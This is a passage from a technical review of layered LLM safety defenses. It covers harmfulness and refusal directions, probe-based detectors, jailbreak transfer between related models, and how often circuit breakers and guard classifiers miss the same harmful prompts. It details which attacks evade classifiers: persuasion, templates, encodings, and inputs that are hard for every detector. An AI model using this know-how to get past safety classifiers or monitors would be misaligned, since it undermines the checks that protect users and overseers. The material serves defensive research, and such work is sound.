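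Adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests could make Llama 3 refuse them, up to 94% of the time for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Because both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues distinguished their effects by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which also sounds like a refusal. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from the activations of harmful requests changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

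This result comes from an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a small cosine similarity. Attacks also differ in which signal they change. Adversarial suffixes and prompt templates generally weakened the refusal signal, and in some cases the model still represented the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the model represent a harmful request as harmless. Persuasion is therefore the most likely of these attacks to expose a gap that circuit breakers and a related classifier share.

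Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness representation into a detector, which they call Latent Guard. For a request with activation hˡ at layer l, it computes

Δ = (1/L) Σₗ [cos(hˡ, μˡ_harmful) − cos(hˡ, μˡ_harmless)].

The two μ vectors are averages over 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, L is the number of layers, and a positive Δ means "harmful". The table compares its accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3 8B. In the attack rows, each column includes only prompts that succeeded against that column's chat model, so the prompts differ between columns.

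| Test prompts (Llama Guard 3 / Latent Guard) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, adversarial suffix | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.2% / 91.0% | 97.8% / 100.0% |
| Harmful, persuasion | 0.0% / 41.6% | 6.8% / 65.0% | 17.8% / 75.0% |
| Harmful, template | 76.0% / 100.0% | 50.0% / 100.0% | 91.4% / 53.5% |
| Harmful, accepted without an attack | 45.5% / 93.9% | 37.3% / 59.3% | 59.4% / 54.6% |
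| Harmless, but refused | 84.4% / 100.0% | 50.0% / 78.5% | 50.0% / 91.6% |

The persuasion results for Llama 3 are the most useful here because Llama Guard 3 comes from the same family. Latent Guard caught 65.0% of the persuasive prompts and Llama Guard 3 caught 6.8%, so for at least 58% of them, the chat model's activations indicated harm but the classifier let the prompt through. Both detectors missed between 28% and 35%. Llama Guard 3 also missed 82% of the persuasive prompts that had worked on Qwen2, which has no known tie to Llama, so persuasion seems to be a general weakness of this classifier rather than one it shares specifically with Llama chat models. However, the attackers had not tried to evade Latent Guard, and Latent Guard reads the harmfulness representation directly, which is not the same as using circuit breakers.

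Fine-tuning seems to affect refusal more than harmfulness. When Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began accepting new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed.

### What pretraining contributes

If harm features come from pretraining and the refusal mechanism from later training, a classifier built from the pretrained checkpoint would inherit the features without the mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced both through the published training checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The directions that represent moral content had nearly stopped changing by the end of pretraining (cosine of 0.999 with their final pretraining form). Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and they stayed there through later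 training. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model.

Moral content is broader than harm, and the two had different effects in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson copied increasing amounts of the model's moral representation from one request to a matched one, using 42 pairs. As more was copied, the model's moral judgments followed the copied content more closely. Its refusals responded to a single harm direction, but copying more had no further effect, and about three quarters of what influenced them lay outside the moral representation. The full test covered only OLMo-3. A smaller check on Llama-3.1-8B suggested that its refusals use broader moral content, so the result may not hold for the Llama family, to which most of the systems here belong.

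*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) similarly reports that probes fitted to base models detected harmful prompts almost as well as probes fitted to the refusal-trained versions of the same models. Their AUC was only 0.026 to 0.043 lower. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, which descends from a pretrained checkpoint, could therefore have inherited much of what Llama chat models use to recognise harm and little of what makes them refuse.

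### From detected content to refusal

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the components that turn detected content into a refusal, using harmful requests and topics that China censors as test cases. In three chat models, Frank identified two kinds of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, that play a role in this process. A "gate" head in the middle layers starts it, and later "amplifier" heads strengthen the refusal signal.

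The main test used 120 pairs of similar prompts, one sensitive and one harmless. The sensitive prompt makes the harmless prompt's ordinary answer less probable. Frank replaced the gate's activation on the sensitive prompt with its activation on the harmless one and measured how much of this gap closed, and also measured how much the reverse swap opened it. In a separate test, Frank switched the gate off and measured the later heads' direct contribution to a refusal.

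| Model | Gate | Gap closed / opened by the swap | Later heads weakened without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% / 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% / 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% / 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Single heads have small effects. By human raters' count, Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests before any intervention and 32 after an intervention on the gate alone. Intervening on ten heads spread across layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. Refusal apparently depends on a distributed process that the gate helps start, and an attack could interrupt that process at several points without removing the harm features that feed it.

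Frank also tested prompts in an unfamiliar encoding. The signal that normally indicates sensitive content fell by 88% in Phi, 70% in Gemma and 66% in Qwen, and the gate lost most of its influence. In Phi, the encoded prompts looked harmless at the gate's layer, but the signal rose above the harmless level in later layers. When Frank inserted the gate's activation from the unencoded prompt, an automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 outputs, up from none. The same test on Qwen produced no refusals, though the check counted only 9 refusals when Qwen received the 120 prompts unencoded.

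The Phi result makes detection failures harder to separate from decision failures, because a signal can appear in the network too late for the components that would use it. The circuit breakers that Zou and colleagues built have a similar limit. Their adapters stop at layer 20, so they cannot respond to a harm signal that appears only in later layers. A classifier trained at all layers could learn to use such a signal, even if both defenses came from the same checkpoint and had the same late harm feature available. Frank did not test circuit breakers or classifiers, so this remains a prediction.

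### What classifiers represent but do not block

Attack results alone cannot show whether a classifier failed to represent the harm or represented it and still output "safe". Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, separated the two cases in Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard. They fitted a linear probe to each classifier's activations on plain prompts. They then applied the probe unchanged to encoded versions of 100 harmful and 100 matched harmless prompts, and compared its predictions with the classifier's outputs.

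Of 19 encodings, only three for Llama Guard 3 and four for WildGuard gave probe readings that passed all the controls on the probe. A clear decision failure remained on just one encoding, where the probe detected harm but the classifier returned "safe" for about 8% of harmful prompts with Llama Guard 3 and 7% with WildGuard. Both figures are imprecise, ranging from 2% to 16% and from 2% to 14% across random splits of the prompts. The rates are similar although one classifier descends from Llama and the other from Mistral, so there is no sign that this failure depends on the base model. It is not clear from these rates whether the two classifiers missed the same prompts.

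Any comparison of harm features needs controls. In the first analysis, Llama Guard 3 appeared to represent the harm in 77 of 100 prompts while blocking none of them, even though the prompts were in an encoding that its base model could not decode at all. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the probe was picking up surface features. They also found that testing the probe on prompts whose plain versions were in its training data inflated the results. Even the results that held up under the controls show only that the information was present, not that the classifier could have used it to reach its verdict.

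### Direct comparisons between related models

No published work appears to compare the harm features in a circuit-breaker model with those in a classifier built from the same checkpoint. Bullwinkel and colleagues fitted separate probes to a Llama 3 model with and without circuit breakers, so the probes' high accuracies do not show that one probe would work on both. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is the closest test of what carries over from a shared base model, but it compares base models with their successors, none of which is a safety classifier.

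Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, from which Meta also built Llama Guard 3. The training prompts came from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from its larger R1 model. On prompt types the probes had not seen, AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 from base model to successor. On OR-Bench, a second prompt collection, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. For Llama, the AUC on XSTest rose from 0.908 on the base model to 0.925 on the chat model.

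The probes stayed accurate even though the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation were the only source of loss and the two groups of prompts formed equal, round clouds, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the successor after a rotation of θ, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%. A probe computes the score w · x + b, so moving x at right angles to w does not change the score, and part of the rotation may have been of this kind.

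The features that carried over partly reflected how harmful a prompt sounded. On XSTest, a classifier that saw only the prompt's characters had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.908 for the Llama probe. On OR-Bench, the two were much closer, at 0.640 for the character classifier and 0.669 for the probe. The Llama probe also flagged 35% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. If circuit breakers and a related classifier both inherited such features, they would tend to miss harmful requests that sound ordinary and block harmless ones that sound dangerous.

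Probes do not always transfer this well. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), probes trained on chat models reached an AUC of only 0.717 on the Mistral base model and 0.700 on the Llama base model, compared with at least 0.97 on the training distribution in their own models. These probes were applied to responses and transferred from chat model to base model, so the studies are not directly comparable. The paper also reports cosines below 0.02 between probes from different model families and interprets them as different detection directions. This result would be expected even if the families represented harm in the same way, because separately trained networks have no common coordinate system and two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016.

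Two detectors can use different directions even within one network. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes probes for categories of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. After the researchers removed the direction one probe used, a new probe trained on the remaining activations was still highly accurate. A circuit-breaker model and its sibling classifier could therefore rely on different copies of much the same information, and an input that hides one copy might leave the other detectable.

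### Similar features with different boundaries

A shared blind spot would be more plausible if the two defenses relied on nearly identical harm features, but they could still place the boundary between harmful and harmless differently.

In a hypothetical example, x measures how dangerous a subject sounds and y measures how usable the instructions are. Detector A flags an input when 0.8x + 0.6y is at least 6, and detector B flags it when 0.6x + 0.8y is at least 6. Their directions are about 16 degrees apart (cosine 0.96), slightly less than the smallest rotation that Tsatsos measured. All four inputs below are harmful.

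| Input (x, y) | Score from A | Score from B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | 7.2 | 5.4 | Only B misses it |
| (0, 9) | 5.4 | 7.2 | Only A misses it |
| (4, 4) | 5.6 | 5.6 | Both miss it |
| (6, 6) | 8.4 | 8.4 | Neither misses it |

Each detector misses two inputs, but they share only one miss. If B's threshold drops to 5, B catches all four inputs and the shared miss disappears, even though neither direction has changed, but B would also block more harmless text.

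Different features do not rule out a joint miss either. Suppose detector C flags an input when x is at least 5, and detector D flags it when y is at least 5. Their directions are at right angles, so they share no feature, but both miss the input (4, 4) because it is weak on both x and y.

Thresholds can shift this way in practice. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models made from them. Hossain and colleagues found a related effect in WildGuard, which refused less often even though it separated harmful from harmless prompts no worse than before.

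### An experiment on one base model

A direct test would start with one base model and its chat version. Researchers would add circuit breakers to the chat version and fine-tune a safety classifier from the base. As a control, they would build a second classifier from an unrelated base model of similar size, train it on the same examples and labels, and set both classifiers to block the same share of harmless prompts. The control is needed because any competent detector will represent harm somehow. If the control's features resembled those behind the circuit breakers as closely as the related classifier's did, the common base would not explain the resemblance.

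Researchers could measure how far the circuit breakers move the activations on each input, for example as 1 minus the cosine similarity used in the rerouting loss. They could then look for features in the original chat model that predict this movement and test whether the same features predict each classifier's verdict. Comparing activations in the finished circuit-breaker model would be misleading because rerouting deliberately changes them.

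Researchers could apply a probe trained on the chat model to the related classifier unchanged, reading activations at the last token of the user's text, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness most clearly. The unrelated classifier needs a method that doesn't depend on a common coordinate system, such as a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features for two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies this method to models with different architectures. In both comparisons, the probe should also outperform a classifier given only the text, and the test should exclude prompts used to fit the probe.

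To settle whether both defenses rely on a candidate feature, researchers could remove the same harm direction from an early layer of the circuit-breaker model and of the related classifier, then repeat the test with unrelated directions of the same size. If removing the harm direction stopped the circuit breakers from activating and changed the classifier's verdicts to "safe" on the same inputs, both would depend on that feature. If only one defense changed, the other would have a different way to recognise those inputs, even if their activations looked similar. Repeating the test with a second classifier, fine-tuned from the chat version, would show whether inheriting the refusal mechanism increases the overlap.

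## Attack transfer between related models

If related models share weaknesses, an adversarial input that works on one should often work on the other. Researchers can test this without looking inside either network, and have done so for many pairs of chat models. The results apply less directly to safety classifiers, which perform a different task and often read different text.

### Attack strength and model similarity

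*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) compares 20 open-weight chat models using 33 kinds of jailbreak. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model past its safety training. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) first published the study as *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. That version describes the same models and attacks, and the detailed figures below come from it.

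The 20 models belong to the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and have between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They include Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to which Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from which NVIDIA built its guard. None of the 20 has circuit breakers or is a safety classifier. An attack can transfer in either direction, so the models make 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs.

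Every model received the same 10,329 adversarial inputs, which combine 313 harmful requests with 33 attack techniques from an existing benchmark. The researchers did not tailor these inputs to any model, so the "source" in a pair is only the model whose results they used to predict the results of the other, the "target".

They sampled ten responses to each input, about two million in total, and had GPT-4o-mini score each response from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. An attack's strength μ is its average score, and its success δ is its highest score:

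μ = (s₁ + … + s₁₀)/10 and δ = max(s₁, …, s₁₀).

An attack counts as successful on the target if δ is at least 0.5. If nine responses are refusals that score 0 and one response scores 0.9, the attack's strength is only 0.09, but it still counts as successful. For nearly one input in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a study that samples one response per input can easily misjudge an attack.

To compare two models' representations, Angell and colleagues used a mutual nearest-neighbour measure. Both models process the same 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, the researchers take the activations at the last token, four fifths of the way through the layers, and find the 100 other instructions with the closest activations. If G is the set of all these links in one model and G′ the set in the other, the similarity is

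m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of links the models share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Here is a toy case with four instructions and one neighbour each:

| Instruction | Nearest in model 1 | Nearest in model 2 | Shared link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Yes |
| B | A | A | Yes |
| C | D | B | No |
| D | C | C | Yes |

The models share three links out of five distinct ones, so m = 3/5 = 0.6. With 100 neighbours per instruction, a similarity of 0.5 means the models share about 67 of them on average. Two unrelated random arrangements would share about one, for a similarity near 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5.

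The measure works across model families because rotating or rescaling a model's activations does not change which instructions are neighbours. The cosine similarity between directions is not very informative across families. Using harmless instructions also keeps refusal behaviour out of the comparison, but the measure can then miss differences that appear only on harmful text.

### What similarity predicted

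For each pair, the researchers measured how well an attack's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. They used AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. They averaged the AUCs for the two directions.

In this sample, every highly similar pair showed strong transfer on this measure, but so did some dissimilar pairs. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the correlation between similarity and transfer as loose and said that models from different families tended to be less similar.

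Transfer can be "strong" in the sense used here even when most attacks fail to transfer. Suppose ten attacks have strengths of 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9 on the source, and only the strongest succeeds on the target. The AUC is 1 because the one success outranks every failure, but only one of the five attacks with a strength of at least 0.5 succeeded on the target. The AUC can also be high because some attacks work better than others against almost any model, which may explain the strong transfer between some dissimilar pairs.

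The evidence is also weaker than it would be with 380 independent pairs. Both plotted measures are the same in either direction, so only 190 pairs are distinct, and each model appears in 19 of them. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, and they form only 15 distinct pairs. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer position that best predicted transfer, so the correlation is probably somewhat stronger than it would be on new models.

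A listener at the talk raised a more basic objection. A Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but its refusals would be very different. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence, but he accepted that someone could construct a counterexample.

Circuit breakers may already be an example. The retain loss preserves the activations for harmless text, so a model should look nearly identical on this measure with and without circuit breakers, yet it resists far more attacks with them. The AUC for this pair could still be high if the few attacks that got through were the ones that had been strongest against the original model. Similarity on harmless text might then predict which attacks are most likely to get past the circuit breakers, but not how many will.

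According to the 2026 version, persona attacks transfer far more often than cipher attacks. Its explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. This fits the earlier finding that persuasive wording can change how harmful a request appears inside a chat model. But as Angell pointed out in the talk, ciphers can also fail because the target doesn't understand the request well enough to give a useful answer. A low transfer rate for ciphers therefore partly reflects the models' abilities, and it does not show that their safety training has different gaps.

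### Does similarity cause transfer?

Similar models may share other things that help attacks transfer, such as safety training data. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues fine-tuned one model on another's answers to harmless instructions, a form of distillation. They did this for three pairs, each with models from two different families.

When Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning they shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, attack transfer from the fine-tuned model to the one it had imitated also rose. Distillation between two models of the same family barely changed their similarity, perhaps because such models already share training data or learned from one another during development.

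This is better evidence of causation than the correlation, but distillation also gives the fine-tuned model the other model's style and habits of answering, and either could affect which attacks work on it. Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different pattern. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer. A useful control would be to fine-tune on a third model's answers and check whether transfer to the original target rises less. In the 2025 version, they wrote that the increase in similarity "causally improves" transfer, but in the abstract of the 2026 version they made the milder claim that raising similarity "systematically increases" it.

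Resistance to attacks can carry over along with weaknesses. In the talk, Angell described a role-play attack that initially had an average strength of almost 0.9 against Qwen-2.5 7B. After Qwen learned from Llama-3.1 8B, which resists this attack, it began to refuse too. Angell did not think there was enough evidence to tell whether the resistance came from Llama or was a side effect of fine-tuning. If it did come from Llama, a defense that resembles the model it protects could share some of that model's strengths as well as its blind spots.

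### From a base model to its descendants

Distillation makes separately trained models more similar, whereas a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that weaknesses of a released model carried over to models fine-tuned from it.

Results are more mixed for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that adversarial images made for a base model often fail after the whole model is fine-tuned. The paper still concludes that the base model's weaknesses persist, because images designed to transfer succeeded more than 86.5% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL. Its measure of success is fairly lenient because it counts a response that opens with the intended phrase and contains no refusal keywords, even if the rest is harmless.

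These results are compatible, because a weakness can survive fine-tuning even when a particular input that exploited it stops working. The failure of an old attack on a new classifier does not by itself show that the classifier has lost its base model's weakness, since a new attack might still exploit it.

Attack transfer had already proved unreliable in 2024. Angell and colleagues cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, by Meade, Patel and Reddy, as evidence that attacks transfer inconsistently, especially to models with heavy safety training. According to Wang and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues found that image attacks transferred poorly between different vision-language models, even when the images were optimised against several models at once. Transfer improved when those models were highly similar.

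*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation for the failures. It distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representations, and shows that two networks can compute the same function in different internal coordinates. Suppose both networks receive a and b and output a − b. Network 1 stores them as (a, b) and subtracts the second number from the first, while network 2 stores them as (b, a) and subtracts the first from the second. Adding 1 to the input a raises both outputs by 1, but adding 1 to the first stored number raises network 1's output and lowers network 2's.

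In the paper's experiments, attacks on the internal representations of language models worked on the attacked models but did not transfer to others. Such attacks could transfer between vision-language models whose internal geometries were sufficiently aligned. Users of a deployed system can normally change only its input, so a difference in internal coordinates would not by itself stop an adversarial prompt from working on an unrelated model. This is another possible reason some of the dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

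### From chat models to classifiers

The 20 models compared all generate answers. A classifier has a different template and training objective, and an attack on it succeeds only if the classifier outputs "safe" or a low score. An attack that makes a chat model more likely to comply may not produce that output.

Some attacks may transfer between chat models because of the models' refusal mechanism. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language* (2025) identifies three properties that correlate with how well adversarial suffixes transfer. The first two are how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction and how far the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction. The third is how much the suffix shifts the activations in other directions. Suffixes that work by weakening refusal may therefore have less effect on Llama Guard 3 than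 on NVIDIA's guard, which began as a finished chat model.

A strong attack on the chat model could even be easier for an output classifier to catch. Angell and colleagues define strength by how helpful and harmful the answers are, and an output classifier reads those answers. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o-mini classified the answer as harmful, so one language model was able to detect every success in the study. GPT-4o-mini's task was easier than a deployed classifier's, though, because it was given the original harmful request without the disguise and didn't have to avoid blocking ordinary traffic.

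Input classifiers read the adversarial prompt itself, so transfer to them is more plausible. The Llama Guard 3 results from Zhao and colleagues are a rough test. The attacks had already succeeded on a chat model, so the share that the classifier missed is a transfer rate. Persuasion attacks transferred at high rates from both Llama 3 and Qwen2, while suffix attacks hardly transferred from either, as expected if suffixes mainly weaken refusal. Only template attacks transferred much better from Llama 3 than from Qwen2, as common lineage predicts. The classifier missed 50.0% of those that had worked on Llama 3 and 8.6% of those that had worked on Qwen2. But the prompts that worked on Llama 3 may simply have been harder to recognise as harmful.

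Tan and colleagues mention earlier work in which adversarial prompts transferred from a pretrained model to versions fine-tuned for classification. This suggests that turning a model into a classifier does not necessarily remove all its weaknesses. However, an attack on an ordinary classification task only has to produce a wrong label, while an attack on a defended chat model has to obtain a useful harmful answer.

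A more direct test could reuse the 10,329 inputs. Researchers would run them through Llama Guard 3 and an unrelated classifier, with thresholds set to block the same share of harmless prompts, and calculate how well an attack's strength on a Llama chat model predicts each classifier's misses. An AUC above 0.5 would mean that stronger attacks are more likely to get past the classifier, and an AUC below 0.5 would mean they are less likely to. If lineage matters, the AUC should be higher for Llama Guard 3 than for the unrelated classifier, and the order should reverse when attack strength is measured on a chat model related to the other classifier.

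### What the case for external classifiers assumes

The 2025 version recommends external classifiers, with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as an example. Angell and colleagues argue that attacks exploit a flaw in a model's representations that strengthening the safeguards in its weights cannot fix. A classifier sits outside the model, so developers can audit, tune and replace it separately. In the 2026 talk, Angell discussed another remedy, training the chat model to respond to a request the same way with or without an attack.

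The recommendation does not specify which base model the classifier should be built from, but the paper's argument implies that the choice matters. If similar representations expose two models to the same attacks, a classifier built from the protected model could have the same flaw. The paper's example includes the first Constitutional Classifiers, which were built from the model they guarded. Such a classifier adds protection if its training repairs the flaw or if the text it reads doesn't trigger the flaw, as is often the case for an output classifier.

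Choosing a different base model might not remove all of the similarity either. Distillation on harmless answers alone made models from different families more similar, and classifiers often train on text that chat models wrote. WildGuard is built on Mistral but was trained partly on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Learning to label an answer differs from learning to write it, so the effect may be much weaker than in distillation. Anthropic's first output classifiers are closer to distillation, because their training loss partly rewards predicting the next token. Developers could check for this effect by applying the nearest-neighbour measure to the classifier and the protected model before and after the classifier's training, giving both models the same plain text without either model's template.

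## How to tell a shared blind spot from inputs that are hard for everyone

The first step is to count the inputs that both defenses miss, but this count alone doesn't show whether the defenses share a blind spot or the inputs were simply hard.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose two layers assess the same harmful inputs. For each input, let m₁ be 1 if the first layer misses it and 0 if it doesn't, and define m₂ the same way for the second layer. The averages of m₁ and m₂ are the layers' miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product m₁m₂ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which gives

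joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂).

The error correlation φ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two layers that each miss 10% of harmful inputs, p₁p₂ is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
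|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A correlated second layer still helps as long as it blocks something the first one lets through. At φ = 0.5 it removes nearly half of the first layer's misses, much less than the 90% a developer would expect from multiplying the miss rates. That reduction may still justify the extra computation and the harmless requests the second layer blocks.

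Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a pair of judges close to the third row. They were among several language models that decided whether to block actions proposed by an AI agent, and 560 of those actions were dangerous enough to block. Each of the two judges missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of the dangerous actions would be missed by both, but the measured figure was 5.2%, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.43.

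The correlation (φ) can reach 1 only if the two layers have equal miss rates. If p₁ is the smaller rate and p₂ the larger, the highest possible value is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))). For layers that miss 2% and 20%, this is about 0.29. At that value, the laxer layer misses everything the stricter one misses, so adding it to the stricter one catches nothing more, even though a φ of 0.29 looks mild.

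### Why difficulty makes failures coincide

Engineers once hoped that programs written independently to the same specification would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was mistaken. They imagined a population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the share of them whose program would fail on input x. If someone picks two programs from this population independently, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, write the average over all inputs as

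joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. If some are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though nobody copied anyone else's mistakes.

The same thing can happen with safety layers. Suppose 90% of harmful inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and that within each group the two layers miss inputs independently.

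| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Missed by each layer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67.24% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.76% |

Each layer misses 10% of inputs overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 1%. The variance in difficulty adds 5.76 percentage points to that joint miss rate. Dividing 0.0576 by 0.09 gives a φ of 0.64, even though the layers share no mechanism and their misses are uncorrelated within each group.

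Even programs that rarely fail can fail together far more often than they would by chance. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. The average program fails 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 3 times in 100,000. They actually fail together 370 times in 100,000, because nearly all the failures fall on a few rare inputs.

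Eckhardt and Lee calculated how variation in input difficulty could affect a system that takes a majority vote among programs. In one hypothetical case, the average program failed twice in 10,000 runs. Getting the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but 17 once the variation in difficulty was included. Later experiments found more joint failures than independence predicts, first among programs written by people and recently among programs written by coding agents. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 coincident failures where independence predicted about 115.

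The 1985 result describes the average over randomly chosen pairs, so a particular pair can do better. Two programs might even fail on entirely different inputs. It also assumes that both programs come from the same population, which is a poor description of a circuit-breaker model and a safety classifier. If each defense has its own difficulty function, the variance becomes a covariance:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

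According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), this covariance cannot be negative if a single underlying difficulty drives both functions in the same direction. It can be negative if different things make an input hard for each defense. Suppose one layer misses 18% of encoded prompts and 2% of persuasive ones, and the other has the reverse rates. With equal numbers of each kind, each layer misses 10% of prompts overall, but their joint miss rate is only 0.36%, below the 1% that independence predicts.

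Difficulty also depends on the detector. Some inputs might be hard for every classifier built from Llama but easy for classifiers built from other models. Among Llama classifiers, these inputs would look like ordinary hard cases. Only a comparison with unrelated classifiers would reveal a blind spot that comes from the shared base model. In the 90/10 example, if unrelated detectors of similar quality missed 10% of each group, general difficulty would not explain the joint miss rate of 6.76%.

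### Three questions about the same pair

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- *Vulnerability to the same requests.* Researchers attack each defense separately, with new prompts for each, and check whether they can obtain the same harmful behaviours past both.
- *Misses on the same prompt.* Researchers give both defenses identical prompts and count how often both miss. The joint-miss formula describes this quantity.
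- *Success against the assembled system.* Researchers attack all the layers together, in the order in which a developer would deploy them.

An invented example with two defenses, A and B, and five harmful requests shows why none of these determines the others.

| Request | Attack on A alone | Attack on B alone | Does one of those prompts pass both defenses when tested separately? | Attack on the assembled system |
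|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds | No | Fails |
| 2 | Succeeds | Succeeds | No | Succeeds |
| 3 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Yes | Succeeds |
| 4 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Yes | Fails |
| 5 | Succeeds | Fails | Yes | Succeeds |

For requests 1 and 2, the attacker needs a different prompt for each defense. Attacking the combined system finds a new prompt that passes both defenses for request 2, but not for request 1. For request 4, a prompt passes each defense alone but fails against the two together, because A changes the model's answer and B blocks the changed version. For request 5, the search against B missed a prompt that the search against A found. Attack searches are limited, so a failed attack doesn't show that no successful prompt exists.

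Circuit breakers alter the text that an output classifier reads, so the two can interact in the way that request 4 describes. The interaction could also help an attacker, for example if partly garbled text were still useful but harder for the classifier to recognise. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested attacks on assembled systems, the attacks did better than the results for the separate components implied, in every comparison precise enough to tell.

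In much of the published evidence, researchers defeated circuit breakers and guard models in separate experiments with different prompts, so those results don't show how often one prompt gets past both.

### Separating the defenses from the attack

A raw correlation between two defenses also reflects the attack method and the choice of harmful requests. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack three times against an undefended chat model, Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests and a different random seed each time. The correlation between the outcomes of any two runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 and averaged 0.62.

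No defense was present, so this correlation arose because the attack tended to succeed on the same requests each time. Two defenses that did nothing would have about the same correlation. A correlation of 0.6 between real defenses therefore wouldn't be evidence of a shared weakness, but it wouldn't show that they were independent either.

The baseline needs several runs. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.50, but a third run brought the average down to 0.30. The attacks must also use separate random seeds. In an earlier version of the study, some defenses shared a random sequence, and where neither defense affected the search, the attack repeated itself. The resulting correlation came from the experiment's design, not the defenses.

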